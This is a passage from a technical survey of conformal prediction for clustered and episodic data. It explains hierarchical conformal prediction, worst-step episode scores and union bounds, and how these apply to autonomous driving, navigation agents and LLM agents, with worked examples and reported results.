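The method of Lee and colleagues, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), also uses every frame, and it guarantees coverage for any number of trips. The threshold is a quantile of weighted scores. Each calibration trip has the weight $1/(K+1)$ and divides it evenly among its frames, so a frame of trip $k$ weighs $w_k=1/((K+1)N_k)$. The new trip has the same weight as the others, but since its scores are unknown, all of its weight goes to infinity. The threshold is the smallest value at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$:

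$$T=\min\Big\{t:\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\cdot\#\{i:\,s(Z_{k,i})\le t\}\;\ge\;1-\alpha\Big\}.$$

If the calibration scores together weigh less than $1-\alpha$, the threshold is infinite.

Suppose the operator has nine calibration trips with 33 frames in all, and the miss level is 20%. Each trip has a weight of 0.1.

| Trip | Errors in metres | Weight of each frame |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0, 1.1 | 0.05 |
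| B | 4.5, 4.1, 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 | 0.02 |
| C | 3.2, 2.4, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.025 |
| D | 1.9, 0.4 | 0.05 |
| E to I, four frames each | none above 1.8 | 0.025 |

The total weight above the threshold may be at most 0.2, and infinity already has weight 0.1. Adding the errors from largest to smallest raises the total to 0.15 with 6.0, 0.17 with 4.5 and 0.19 with 4.1. Adding 3.2 would raise it to 0.215, above the limit, so the threshold is 3.2 metres.

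Other methods give smaller thresholds on the same data. Ordinary split conformal prediction on all 33 frames takes the 28th smallest error, 2.0 metres, and pooling CDFs gives 1.9 metres. Subsampling once takes the second largest of nine errors, which can be as large as 4.5 metres. The draw has a 55% chance of containing at most one error above 2 metres, in which case the threshold is 2 metres or less.

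### Why HCP works

Suppose the operator also knew the new trip's scores. Each of the $K+1$ trips gets equal weight, divided evenly among its frames, and $q$ is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. Reordering the trips, or the frames inside a trip, doesn't change $q$. The new frame is equally likely to be any frame of its trip, and the trip is equally likely to be any of the $K+1$. The probability that the new score is at most $q$ is therefore the expected weight at or below $q$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The operator doesn't actually know the new trip's scores, so HCP puts their weight at infinity. This can only raise the threshold, so the new score is still at or below it with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

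Lee and colleagues also prove an upper limit, for data in which no two trips share a score. Moving a weight of $1/(K+1)$ to infinity costs at most that much extra coverage. The quantile can overshoot its level by at most the weight of a single score, which is again no more than $1/(K+1)$. Hence

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{new observation covered})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{2}{K+1}.$$

For the fleet operator with 200 trips and a 10% miss level, coverage is between 90% and 91%. The threshold is the 9,045th smallest of the 10,000 frame scores, compared with the 9,001st under ordinary split conformal prediction. With nine trips and a 20% miss level, the coverage limits are 80% and 100%, so the upper limit is uninformative.

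The smallest useful miss level is $1/(K+1)$, the same as for $K$ single scores, because at any smaller level the weight at infinity alone exceeds the miss level. Recording more frames per trip therefore doesn't allow a smaller miss level, though it does make the threshold more stable.

HCP also strengthens the guarantee for repeated subsampling. If the number of draws is very large, each frame of a trip appears about equally often, so averaging the p-values gives nearly the same threshold as HCP. Lee and colleagues show that for any number of draws, repeated subsampling is the same as HCP on a resampled version of the data. Its coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha$, not just $1-2\alpha$, provided that the data, including the cluster sizes, are hierarchically exchangeable.

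### A simulation with few groups and with many

Lee and colleagues compared these methods at a target of 80%, in 500 trials with 1,000 test points each. Two members of the same group had a correlation of 0.5 in their outcome noise and in their input features. The researchers trained a linear regression on half the groups and calibrated it on the other half, so with 20 groups they had ten for calibration.

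| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Mean width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling CDFs | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| Subsampling once | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

With ten calibration groups, HCP puts 1/11 of the weight at infinity, so it has to use roughly the 88th percentile of the observed scores to reach an 80% target. This is why it overcovers. Subsampling once came closer to the target and gave narrower intervals. Its coverage should be 9/11, or 81.8%, by the rank formula, which matches the simulation.

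With 50 calibration groups, HCP and subsampling once give nearly the same widths, but HCP's coverage varies less from trial to trial. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for HCP and 5.6 for subsampling once.

The figures for double conformal are harder to interpret. As Lee and colleagues define it, the method needs at least nine observations per group at this target, so every interval should be infinite with groups of two or five. The reported widths are finite, so their code must have handled this case differently.

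An operator with 20 trips may not want to set aside half of them for training. Lee and colleagues offer a variant of HCP for this case. The engineers retrain the model once for each trip, leaving that trip out, and score the trip with the resulting model. Every trip then serves for both training and calibration, but the proven coverage drops to $1-2\alpha$.

### What pooling all frames does to average coverage

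Many engineers would put all frames into one calibration set. Lee and colleagues' analysis of pooling CDFs shows how much this can reduce average coverage when all trips have the same number of frames, $N$.

With equal sizes, the average of the trips' CDFs is the CDF of all $KN$ frames together. The threshold from pooling CDFs is therefore the smallest score at which a share $1-\alpha$ of all frames lies at or below it. HCP gives each frame the weight $\frac{1}{(K+1)N}$ instead of $\frac{1}{KN}$, so by its weights the share at or below the same threshold is at least

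$$(1-\alpha)\frac{K}{K+1}=1-\alpha',\qquad \alpha'=\alpha+\frac{1-\alpha}{K+1}.$$

Pooling CDFs at miss level $\alpha$ is thus the same as HCP at miss level $\alpha'$, so its average miss rate is at most $\alpha'$. Ordinary split conformal prediction on the pooled frames uses the rank $\lceil (KN+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, which is at least as high as the rank used when pooling CDFs, so the same bound holds. With either method, average coverage therefore falls at most $(1-\alpha)/(K+1)$ below the target $1-\alpha$.

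The table gives the largest average miss rate that pooling can produce, whatever the number of frames per trip.

| Calibration trips | 10% intended | 1% intended | 0.1% intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 11.8% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

For 200 trips and a 10% miss level, the loss in coverage is under half a percentage point. An engineer who pools frames and then checks average coverage on new trips will probably see nothing wrong, although realised coverage varies more than it would with 10,000 independent calibration frames. At a 0.1% miss level, the actual miss rate can be six times the intended one. The earlier example in which all frames of a trip share one score came close to this limit, with a miss rate of 0.5%.

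The argument fails when trips differ in length, because pooling gives longer trips more weight. Dunn and colleagues simulated data in which one group had 1,000 observations and every other group had five. With 20 groups, pooling the raw observations would give the large group 91% of the weight, while pooling CDFs gives it 5%. In their simulation, coverage from pooling CDFs was about 5 points below the 90% target with 20 or more groups, although groups differed far more from each other than observations did within a group.

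### Good average coverage with bad clusters

A guarantee for one observation from a new cluster averages over clusters. With the 2.4-metre threshold, the margin fails in no frames on dry trips and in 20% of frames on rainy ones. Average coverage of 90% would also allow the margin to fail in every frame of one trip in ten. Shen and Yu (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries*, raise this problem for medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. The prediction sets may be too narrow for a high-risk clinic and too wide for the others, even when average coverage is correct. Shen and Yu let the threshold depend on observed features, which gives approximate coverage for groups that the analyst specifies in advance.

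When inputs vary continuously, no method that returns finite intervals can give an exact guarantee for every possible input under all distributions. Lee and colleagues therefore aim for an intermediate guarantee in the special case of repeated measurements, where the data contain several outcomes for the same input. For example, an engineer who wants to predict how long an agent's run will take might run the agent five times on each of 1,000 tasks.

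Let $\alpha(x)$ be the miss rate for input $x$. HCP guarantees that its average is at most $\alpha$, while the variant HCP² guarantees that

$$\mathbb E\big[\alpha(X)^2\big]\le\alpha^2.$$

Squaring gives large miss rates more influence, so this condition limits how unevenly misses can be spread across inputs. With a 10% miss level, the ordinary guarantee allows up to 20% of inputs to have a miss rate above one half, while the stronger guarantee allows at most 4%.

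HCP² works with pairs. If two outcomes for the same input are independent, both exceed the threshold with probability $\alpha(x)^2$, which happens exactly when the smaller of the two scores exceeds it. HCP² therefore replaces the scores in each group by the smaller score of every pair, and takes the $1-\alpha^2$ quantile instead of the $1-\alpha$ quantile. The smaller quantity $\alpha^2$ also has to be at least $1/(K+1)$, so a 10% miss level now needs 99 groups with repeated measurements instead of nine. (If inputs differ in how often they have repeats, the guarantee applies to the kind of input that has at least two.)

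How much HCP² widens the intervals depends on the score. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of two measurements with a 20% miss level, which made the target for the average squared miss rate 0.04. In one setting, the noise was much larger for some inputs than for others. With the plain absolute error as the score, HCP had an average squared miss rate of 0.111. HCP² reduced it to 0.041, but this took intervals wide enough to cut the ordinary miss rate from 20% to 10%. With errors divided by an estimate of the local noise, HCP was already at 0.041, and HCP² widened the intervals very little.

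They also tested both methods on the Lorenz 96 model, a simplified, chaotic simulation of the atmosphere. For a short-range forecast, the average interval width was 1.49 with HCP and 1.58 with HCP². For a forecast ten times further ahead, it was 10.4 with HCP and 22.0 with HCP². HCP's average squared miss rate at the longer range was 0.17, not far below its average miss rate of 0.23, so for most starting conditions its intervals missed either almost always or almost never.

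Lee and colleagues prove the result only for repeated measurements, but their argument requires just that two observations be independent given their cluster. The result should therefore also hold for frames that the operator draws independently at random from each trip. On the rainy and dry trips, the condition would raise the threshold from 2.4 to about 2.58 metres and lower the miss rate in rain from 20% to 14%.

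### The frames of a trip come in order

Children in a classroom meet the condition that observations within a cluster can be reordered, if the analyst lists them at random. Frames in a trip don't meet this condition, and the start of a trip, such as leaving a car park, may also differ systematically from its middle.

Shuffling the frames within each trip guarantees that the condition holds. If the trips are exchangeable, they remain so after each is shuffled separately, and the proof of HCP then applies without any assumption about how the frames depend on one another. The operator doesn't have to shuffle the calibration trips, because HCP gives all frames of a trip the same weight regardless of their order.

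Shuffling changes what the guarantee covers, because the first frame of a shuffled new trip is a frame drawn at random from the whole trip. HCP therefore covers a randomly chosen moment with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but this guarantee does not apply to the next moment or to any other particular one. Suppose that every conversation with a chatbot lasts ten messages and that the score exceeds the threshold only on the tenth. HCP then covers a random message with probability 90% but never covers the tenth.

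Coverage at a random moment is enough for an operator who audits randomly chosen frames or wants to know what share of all driving time the margin covers. It is not enough for a planner that has to brake now, which needs coverage at the current moment.

An operator who cares about a particular position can calibrate on that position alone. Taking the tenth message of every conversation that has one gives one score per conversation, and ordinary split conformal prediction then covers the tenth message of a new conversation with at least ten messages. This is the same as subsampling once, except that the choice of message is fixed instead of random. A guarantee at each of ten positions needs ten thresholds.

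### Users about whom the operator already knows something

HCP makes predictions for a cluster with no observations yet. Often the cluster has a few, for example when a user has had five conversations with a chatbot and the operator wants to predict something about the sixth.

Dunn and colleagues considered using only data from the cluster being predicted. Split conformal prediction on one user's conversations is valid if the conversations are exchangeable, but a 10% miss level needs at least nine conversations. Dunn and colleagues also shifted the estimate of the cluster's mean towards the mean of all clusters, which can narrow the intervals but doesn't lower the minimum of nine.

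Adding the user's five conversations to HCP's calibration data as one more cluster is not valid either. This user's total is five only because the operator is predicting now, whereas the other users' totals were not set that way. The cluster sizes are therefore not exchangeable, which violates an assumption in the proof of HCP.

Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, get around this by lending the new cluster a size. With $o$ observations already seen in the new cluster, their method, Generalized HCP, goes as follows:

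1. Take the clusters that have more than $o$ observations as candidates, and use the remaining clusters to train a general model. In the experiments, at most half the clusters could be candidates, namely those with sizes closest to $o$.
2. Pick one candidate at random as the donor. Assign its size $N$ to the new cluster and drop the donor from the calibration data.
3. In each remaining candidate and in the new cluster, use the first $\lfloor o/2\rfloor$ observations to adapt the model to that cluster. In the experiments, the adapted prediction was a weighted average of the general model's prediction and the mean of these observations.
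4. Score the other observations and compute a weighted quantile as in HCP. The new cluster's weight is divided among its $N-\lfloor o/2\rfloor$ scores, and only the $N-o$ scores that nobody has seen yet go to infinity.

With $M$ candidates, including the donor, the weight at infinity is

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{N-o}{N-\lfloor o/2\rfloor}.$$

If ten candidates have 21 observations each and the operator has seen 20 from the new cluster, this is 1/110, or 0.9%. HCP with ten calibration clusters puts 9.1% there. If the final size of the new cluster is known, for instance because each participant in a study completes exactly 30 conversations, the operator can use that size and doesn't need a donor. Ordinary hierarchical exchangeability is then enough.

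Mallick and colleagues prove coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for the next observation under three assumptions. The clusters' underlying distributions are exchangeable. The sizes of the reference clusters are exchangeable too, and unrelated to those distributions. Within a cluster, the observations are independent draws from its distribution. HCP allows a cluster's size to depend on its distribution, and it asks only that observations within a cluster can be reordered, so Generalized HCP is more demanding on both points. (Mallick and colleagues report that moderate violations of the condition on sizes had little effect in their experiments, but the guarantee no longer holds there.)

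They tested the method at a 90% target in 1,000 simulated data sets and in 1,000 trials on incomes from the American Community Survey. Each simulated data set had 20 reference clusters of 21 observations. For each income trial, they drew 20 census areas in California as reference clusters and one more as the new cluster, then predicted the income of one foreign-born full-time worker in the new area.

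| Observations already seen | Coverage, simulation | Mean width | Coverage, incomes | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 34.2 | 98.3% | $523,195 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 27.5 | 97.0% | $315,773 |
| 10 | 91.8% | 21.2 | 96.3% | $247,714 |
| 15 | 91.0% | 17.5 | 95.0% | $200,557 |
| 20 | 89.3% | 13.6 | 93.8% | $174,906 |
| HCP, which uses none | 92.6% | 33.5 | 98.3% | $531,277 |

The simulated coverage had a standard error of about one percentage point, so 89.3% is consistent with the target. On the income data, split conformal prediction using only the area's own data gave infinite intervals when there were fewer than 20 observations and intervals averaging $211,223 wide when there were 20.

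Part of the gain comes from HCP's weakness with few clusters. With ten calibration clusters and a 10% miss level, HCP has to use the 99th percentile of the observed scores. With 200 trips, it would use about the 90.5th, so this part of the gain would be small. The rest comes from adapting the model to the cluster. When Mallick and colleagues left this step out of the simulation, the interval width with 20 observations was 26.7 instead of 13.6. The simulated clusters differed from one another far more than observations within a cluster did, which is when adaptation helps most. For users who all behave much alike, a few earlier conversations would narrow the intervals by less.

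Because the donor is random, two analysts with the same data can also get different intervals. Mallick and colleagues describe a version that averages over all possible donors, but it must use the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile to keep the guarantee, which usually makes the intervals wider.

The method suits returning users better than trips under way. If the operator reduces each conversation to one score, a user's conversations may be close to independent draws from that user's habits, at least while those habits don't change. But the frames from the first ten minutes of a trip are consecutive, so they are a poor sample of the whole trip. Shuffling can't fix this, because the operator would have to mix in frames from the part of the trip that hasn't happened yet.

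## Using whole trips or runs as units and scoring their worst moment

Coverage at a random moment is too weak a guarantee for a car that has to be safe at every moment. The 2.4-metre margin from the weather example covers 90% of frames on average, but in rain it misses one frame in five. If a trip has 50 frames and the errors within it are independent given the weather, practically every rainy trip contains a miss, and so do about half of all trips.

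Roboticists therefore tend to state their requirement for the whole episode. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) require a robot to keep its distance from pedestrians at every time step of its mission, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A single collision makes the mission a failure, however well the other steps went. For agents that follow instructions, mistakes also compound over the run. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) study agents that walk through a building by following written directions. After a wrong turn, the agent sees different surroundings and continues from a place where the directions no longer apply. If harm at any moment ruins the episode, it is natural to give each episode one score and one guarantee.

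### One score per episode

Let $s_{i,t}$ be the score at step $t$ of episode $i$, which has $T_i$ steps. The episode's score is its worst step,

$$S_i=\max_{1\le t\le T_i}s_{i,t},$$

and ordinary split conformal prediction on $S_1,\ldots,S_n$ gives the threshold $\hat q$. The largest of several numbers is at most $\hat q$ exactly when all of them are, so

$$P(s_{n+1,t}\le\hat q\ \text{ for every step } t)=P(S_{n+1}\le\hat q)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

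The inequality follows from the ordinary rank argument. The same fixed rule turns each episode into one number, so exchangeable episodes give exchangeable scores. The proof doesn't depend on how the steps inside an episode are related, so they can be independent or nearly identical, and errors can cluster. The episodes still have to be exchangeable with one another, and trips by the same driver may not be.

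For the fleet operator with 200 trips and a 10% miss level, the threshold is the 181st smallest of the 200 worst-frame errors. In the earlier example with nine trips and a 20% miss level, the three largest worst-frame errors were 6.0, 4.5 and 3.2 metres. The threshold is the 8th smallest of the nine, 4.5 metres, whereas hierarchical conformal prediction gave 3.2. In the weather example, covering all 50 frames on 90% of trips requires a threshold of about 2.99 metres instead of 2.4. The increase is modest only because no error in that example can exceed 3 metres.

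The operator has to score every frame for this to work. If the score is the maximum over 50 sampled frames, the guarantee covers only 50 sampled frames on a new trip, and the worst moment may fall between them.

### Coverage of every step and coverage of the average step

Episode coverage implies that the average step is covered too. Let $R$ be the share of steps in the new episode that the threshold covers. If it covers all of them, $R=1$, and otherwise $R$ is at least 0. So $R$ is never smaller than the indicator of full coverage, and taking expectations gives

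$$\mathbb E[R]\ge P(\text{all steps covered})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The converse fails. In the earlier example, where only the tenth and last message of each conversation exceeds the threshold, the threshold covers 90% of messages but no complete conversation. More generally, suppose that all episodes have $T$ steps and the average share of missed steps is $m$. The expected number of misses per episode is then $Tm$, and the probability of at least one miss cannot exceed it. That probability also cannot be below $m$, because no episode can miss more than all of its steps. Hence

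$$m\le P(\text{at least one miss})\le \min(1,\,Tm).$$

If episodes have 50 steps and the average miss rate is 1% per step, between 1% and 50% of episodes can contain a miss. The share is 1% when every miss falls in an episode that misses at every step, and 50% when no episode has more than one miss.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent's confidence can match its success rate at each step without giving the right probability that the whole run succeeds. In traces from four language models, with up to 50 steps per run, they found that errors at different steps were dependent on one another, and that averaging over all points in the runs could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

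### Splitting the miss level over the steps

Lindemann and colleagues reach the same kind of guarantee without taking a maximum over steps. For each of the $T$ steps, they use the calibration trajectories' errors at that step to set a separate threshold with miss level $\delta/T$. By the union bound, the probability of a miss at one or more steps is at most the sum of the per-step miss levels, $T\times\delta/T=\delta$, however the steps depend on one another.

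*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner accept less confidence at some steps than at others, and bounds the probability of failure by the sum of the miss levels allowed at each step. With the same level $\alpha$ at each of $k$ steps, the bound is $k\alpha$. One demonstration uses 95% regions around moving obstacles, and at that level the bound reaches 100% after 20 steps.

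The table shows what the two approaches require for 50 steps and a 10% miss level for the whole episode. The last two rows assume a very large calibration set and normally distributed errors with mean zero.

| | Worst-step score | Level split over steps |
|---|---|---|
| Miss level for each threshold | 10% | 0.2% |
| Fewest calibration episodes | 9 | 499 |
| Threshold with 200 episodes | 181st smallest | infinite |
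| Threshold with 1,000 episodes | 901st smallest | 999th smallest |
| Margin if steps are independent | 3.07 standard deviations | 3.09 |
| Margin if all steps share one error | 1.64 standard deviations | 3.09 |

Splitting the miss level across the 50 steps adds almost no width when the steps are independent, but it adds a lot when errors persist through the episode, because the union bound counts the same failure 50 times. The number of episodes is a bigger limitation, since each step's threshold needs enough data to support a 0.2% miss level.

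Lindemann and colleagues simulated three walking pedestrians over 20 steps, using 2,000 trajectories for calibration and 500 for testing. The prediction regions contained the pedestrians' actual positions at every step in 498 of the 500 test trajectories, or 99.6% against a target of 95%.

Next they simulated a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a real-time driving simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds with two decisions per second, or 60 steps. They had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, so dividing the 5% by 60 would have set each threshold at the largest of the 1,500 errors. They divided it by 30 instead, which brings the sum over all 60 steps to 10%.

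The car violated the safety distance in one of 100 test runs. But Lindemann and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply to that controller, because they softened the safety constraint so that the planner could always find a solution, and for each forecast horizon they used the smallest threshold from any point in the run.

### Errors that grow with time, and episodes of varying length

The clear advantage of splitting the level is that each step gets its own threshold. A forecast half a second ahead can have a tight margin, while one five seconds ahead can have a wide margin. A plain maximum gives both the same margin, set by the distant forecasts.

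Dividing each error by a typical size for its horizon removes this problem. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, plan parking manoeuvres from camera images with a neural network that predicts how a vehicle will move under a proposed sequence of controls. Their score for a recorded trajectory is

$$S=\max_{h,d}\frac{|\text{error at horizon } h \text{ in coordinate } d|}{\sigma_{h,d}},$$

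where the coordinates are positions and headings, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error in the training data for that horizon and coordinate. The margin at each horizon is then $\hat q\,\sigma_{h,d}$. If $\hat q$ is 0.9 and the scales are 0.2 metres for the next moment and 2 metres for a distant one, the margins are 0.18 and 1.8 metres. Dividing also lets one maximum combine metres with degrees.

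The scales have to be fixed before calibration. If engineers computed them from the calibration errors, the calibration trajectories would affect the scales used to score them but the new trajectory would not, so the scores would no longer be exchangeable. Scales that are fixed in advance but badly chosen only widen the margins.

Feliren and colleagues adjust for the model's confidence instead. At each step, their agent assigns a probability to every available action. They divide each action's score by $2-p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest of these probabilities. For example, if the score before division is one minus the action's probability and the threshold is 0.6, another action needs a probability of at least 37% to enter the prediction set when the top action has 95%, but only 4% when the top action has 40%.

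The maximum score works for episodes of any length, whereas the union bound needs a fixed maximum number of steps. The operator can apply the threshold from the first step without knowing when the episode will end. But long episodes have more chances to fail, and the guarantee averages over lengths. If half of all conversations have ten messages and half have a hundred, and errors on different messages are independent, a threshold that covers 90% of complete conversations fails in about 2% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones.

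### Navigation agents in unfamiliar buildings

Feliren and colleagues compared their method, Episode-Normalized Conformal Prediction (ENCP), with split conformal prediction on all steps pooled together. They used four navigation models and two sets of routes through photographed buildings, Room-to-Room (R2R) and REVERIE. At each step the agent chooses the next viewpoint or stops, and the prediction set contains the actions that might be correct. These are the results for two of the models, DUET and HAMT, at a 10% miss level, with one minus the action's probability as the basic score.

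| Model and routes | Steps covered, pooled | Mean set size | Steps covered, ENCP | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, R2R | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT, R2R | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| DUET, REVERIE | 87.1% | 5.3 | 97.5% | 8.8 |
| HAMT, REVERIE | 92.9% | 4.3 | 99.0% | 5.3 |

Dependence between the steps of a route is probably not the main cause of the pooled method's shortfalls, although Feliren and colleagues blame it. With 200 exchangeable episodes of equal length, pooling lowers average coverage by less than half a point, but the shortfall for DUET on R2R is 4.6 points. Another explanation is that the calibration routes came from buildings the models had seen in training, while the test routes came from other buildings. HAMT on REVERIE fits this explanation. It is the only case where ENCP still reached its target for complete episodes after the change of buildings,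 and the pooled method also met its own target there at all three miss levels tested.

In the other five combinations of model and routes, ENCP's coverage of complete episodes in the new buildings fell below its target. It exceeded the target for steps only because covering whole episodes is much stricter and leaves slack. When Feliren and colleagues instead randomly split one pool of episodes 300 times, average coverage of complete episodes was within 0.2 points of the target. So the method achieves the coverage the theorem guarantees when episodes are exchangeable, but a new building breaks that condition.

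Larger sets are less useful in practice, because an agent can act on a set of one action but has to ask for help with a larger one. DUET reached its goal on 71.2% of R2R routes without help. When it asked at every set with more than 8 actions, a simulated helper who knew the route stepped in at 32.3% of decisions, and success rose to 91.1%. Asking at every set with more than one action raised success to 98.8%, but the agent then asked at 68.7% of decisions. Help also changes the rest of the route, so the coverage result does not apply to assisted runs.

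### Language-model agents

In some agents, a separate product handles each step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the variant of an attack. If the first stage classifies an attack as normal traffic, the second never examines it.

An engineer who has both stages' scores on the same runs can calibrate their maximum, as Li recommends. Stages from different vendors may expose only pass or fail results, and in that case their miss levels have to be added. Li split a 10% miss level evenly between the two stages and tested six language models on two datasets. Average coverage of complete runs was 92.7%.

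The sum is too cautious when the stages fail on the same inputs. For two stages with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ that fail together with probability $q_{12}$, the exact rate is

$$P(\text{at least one miss})=p_1+p_2-q_{12},$$

so two 5% stages that fail together 2% of the time have a combined miss rate of 8%. To claim the reduction, the engineer has to show from audited runs that the overlap exists. This requires at least one run in which both stages failed. If the overlap is 1%, it takes 299 runs to see such a case with 95% probability.

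For longer chains, Li proves that one may subtract the overlap between neighbouring steps, meaning the probability that both fail, from the sum of the miss levels. With 50 steps, a miss level of 0.2% each, and a 0.15% overlap between neighbours, the bound drops from 10% to 2.65%. Subtracting the overlaps of all pairs is invalid. For example, if three stages always fail together, 4% of the time, that calculation gives $12\%-12\%=0$, but the true failure rate is 4%.

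The measured gains were modest. With a large enough audit, checking directly for a failure at either stage tightened the bound by 13.7% compared with the plain sum. Using only each stage's own certificate and the overlap between them tightened it by 0.6%. Li also warns that one labelling pattern makes stages look more alike than they are. If the first stage's category determines which labels the second can choose from, a mistake in the category forces a mistake in the label. Removing this pattern lowered the measured correlation between failures from nearly 1 to between 0 and 0.78.

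In other runs an early mistake is harmless. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that can look up more documents before answering. At each turn the model writes several answers, and the paper's method, MiCP, stops the run when they agree closely enough. The danger is stopping before the correct answer has appeared. MiCP therefore sets the stopping threshold for turn $t$ using calibration questions whose correct answer has not come up yet, so that roughly a share $\alpha_t$ of them would stop there.

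The shares can differ between turns, subject to

$$\sum_t(1-c_t)\,\alpha_t\le(1-c)\,\alpha.$$

Here $c_t$ is the share of questions still running at turn $t$ that the model can answer at that turn, and $c$ is the share it can answer at some turn. If the model eventually finds the answer to 80% of questions and the overall miss level is 10%, the right-hand side is 2%. Zhou and colleagues choose the shares on separate data to balance using fewer turns against getting better answers.

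MiCP guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the final set of answers contains the correct answer if the model ever produced it, and the label "Can't Answer" if it did not. Zhou and colleagues report that MiCP reached its target coverage on question-answering benchmarks with fewer turns, lower cost and smaller sets. The unit is still a whole run, but scoring its worst turn would make no sense, because a wrong guess at turn one does no harm if the run continues.

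### Bounding an average loss per episode

Conformal risk control lets the operator decide how bad each episode was, and bounds the average. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss of episode $i$ when the threshold is $\lambda$. It has to lie between 0 and a known maximum $B$, and it must never rise when the threshold rises. The method takes the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\cdots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

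If the episodes are exchangeable, the expected loss of a new episode is then at most $\alpha$.

The proof follows the one for hierarchical conformal prediction, except that the operator replaces the new episode's unknown loss with the maximum $B$, whereas the earlier method set unknown scores to infinity. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold cannot increase the loss.

Different losses give methods that have already appeared:

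- If the loss is 1 when the threshold misses any step and 0 otherwise, the result is the worst-step method.
- If the loss is the share of steps missed, the result is the threshold of hierarchical conformal prediction. On the nine trips, a threshold of 3.2 metres misses half of the frames of trip A and two fifths of those of trip B. The formula gives $(0.5+0.4+1)/10=0.19$, within the limit of 0.2, and any lower threshold exceeds the limit.

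The dispute between covering a random moment and covering all moments is partly about which loss to use, and an engineer can choose a loss in between. If the planner can tolerate two missed frames in a row, the loss can be 1 for a trip with at least three missed frames in a row and 0 for any other trip. If large errors do more harm than small ones, the loss can be the trip's largest excess over the margin, capped at 10 metres. Keeping the average of that loss at or below 5 centimetres would take at least 199 trips, because $B/(n+1)$ alone must not exceed the target.

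### Few episodes and wide margins

A small miss level requires many trips, however many frames each trip has, and simulation helps less than one might expect. Lindemann and colleagues collected 2,600 trajectories for training, calibration and testing at the CARLA intersection. Each lasted 30 seconds, so collecting them took almost 22 hours of real time.

Because the worst step determines the whole episode's score, the method is also sensitive to rare faults in the data. If the labelling software gets the true distance badly wrong in one frame out of 500, and each trip has 50 frames, nearly 10% of trips will contain such an error. That is enough to largely determine the threshold at a 10% miss level. These errors would barely affect a method that averages over frames.

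Wide margins can leave a planner with no feasible path. This happened at the CARLA intersection when Lindemann and colleagues tried to plan the whole route in advance, because the regions around the pedestrians' predicted positions far in the future were too large. They instead had the car plan only five seconds ahead and replan at every step. In the simpler simulation, where both approaches were feasible, replanning lowered the planner's objective (which it minimizes) from an average of 414 to 367. The guarantee still holds with replanning because its proof requires only that every one-step-ahead forecast error stay within its margin.

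Liang and colleagues dropped the episode guarantee in their short-range planner, which looks 50 steps ahead. Like adaptive conformal inference, the planner adjusts its margins as it observes errors and controls only the average miss rate over time.

### When the planner chooses the trajectory

A planner usually examines many trajectories and executes the one that looks best. JEPA-Shield guarantees coverage for a single trajectory, with a 5% miss level. Kim and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once, so extending it to the chosen plan requires also assuming that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories.

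There are good reasons to doubt that the planner's chosen trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. For the tractor-trailer, the planner samples 640 candidates in each of six rounds, 3,840 in all, before every move. Some look safe only because the model mispredicts them, and a search for trajectories that look safe and efficient will tend to favour these. With just ten candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of a wrong margin, the chance that at least one margin is wrong is 65%. In the worst case, the planner always picks a wrong one when it can, so its choice is wrong 65% of the time. The calibration trajectories also came from recorded controls chosen by an expert or an ordinary controller, and these may differ systematically from the plans that the search produces.

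For the tractor-trailer, the guarantee covers a single 4.8-second plan if the vehicle executes it without replanning. In practice, the planner replans every 0.2 seconds, so the parking episode as a whole has no guarantee. One successful manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds and used about 127 plans.

Kim and colleagues still observed no collision or other violation in 288 simulated parking trials with three vehicle set-ups. Without the conformal margins, unsafe episodes occurred in two of the three set-ups, and the success rate for the tractor-trailer fell from 82.3% to 72.9%. This is evidence that the margins help, but it does not confirm the 5% miss level, because an error larger than the margin need not cause a collision. Zero violations in 288 trials is also compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%.

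Lindemann and colleagues avoid the selection problem by predicting the pedestrians instead of the robot. They assume that the robot's actions do not change how the pedestrians walk, so the same region around each pedestrian is valid for every path the planner considers. The assumption is reasonable for a car that keeps well away from pedestrians, but it fails if they step back when the car edges forward.

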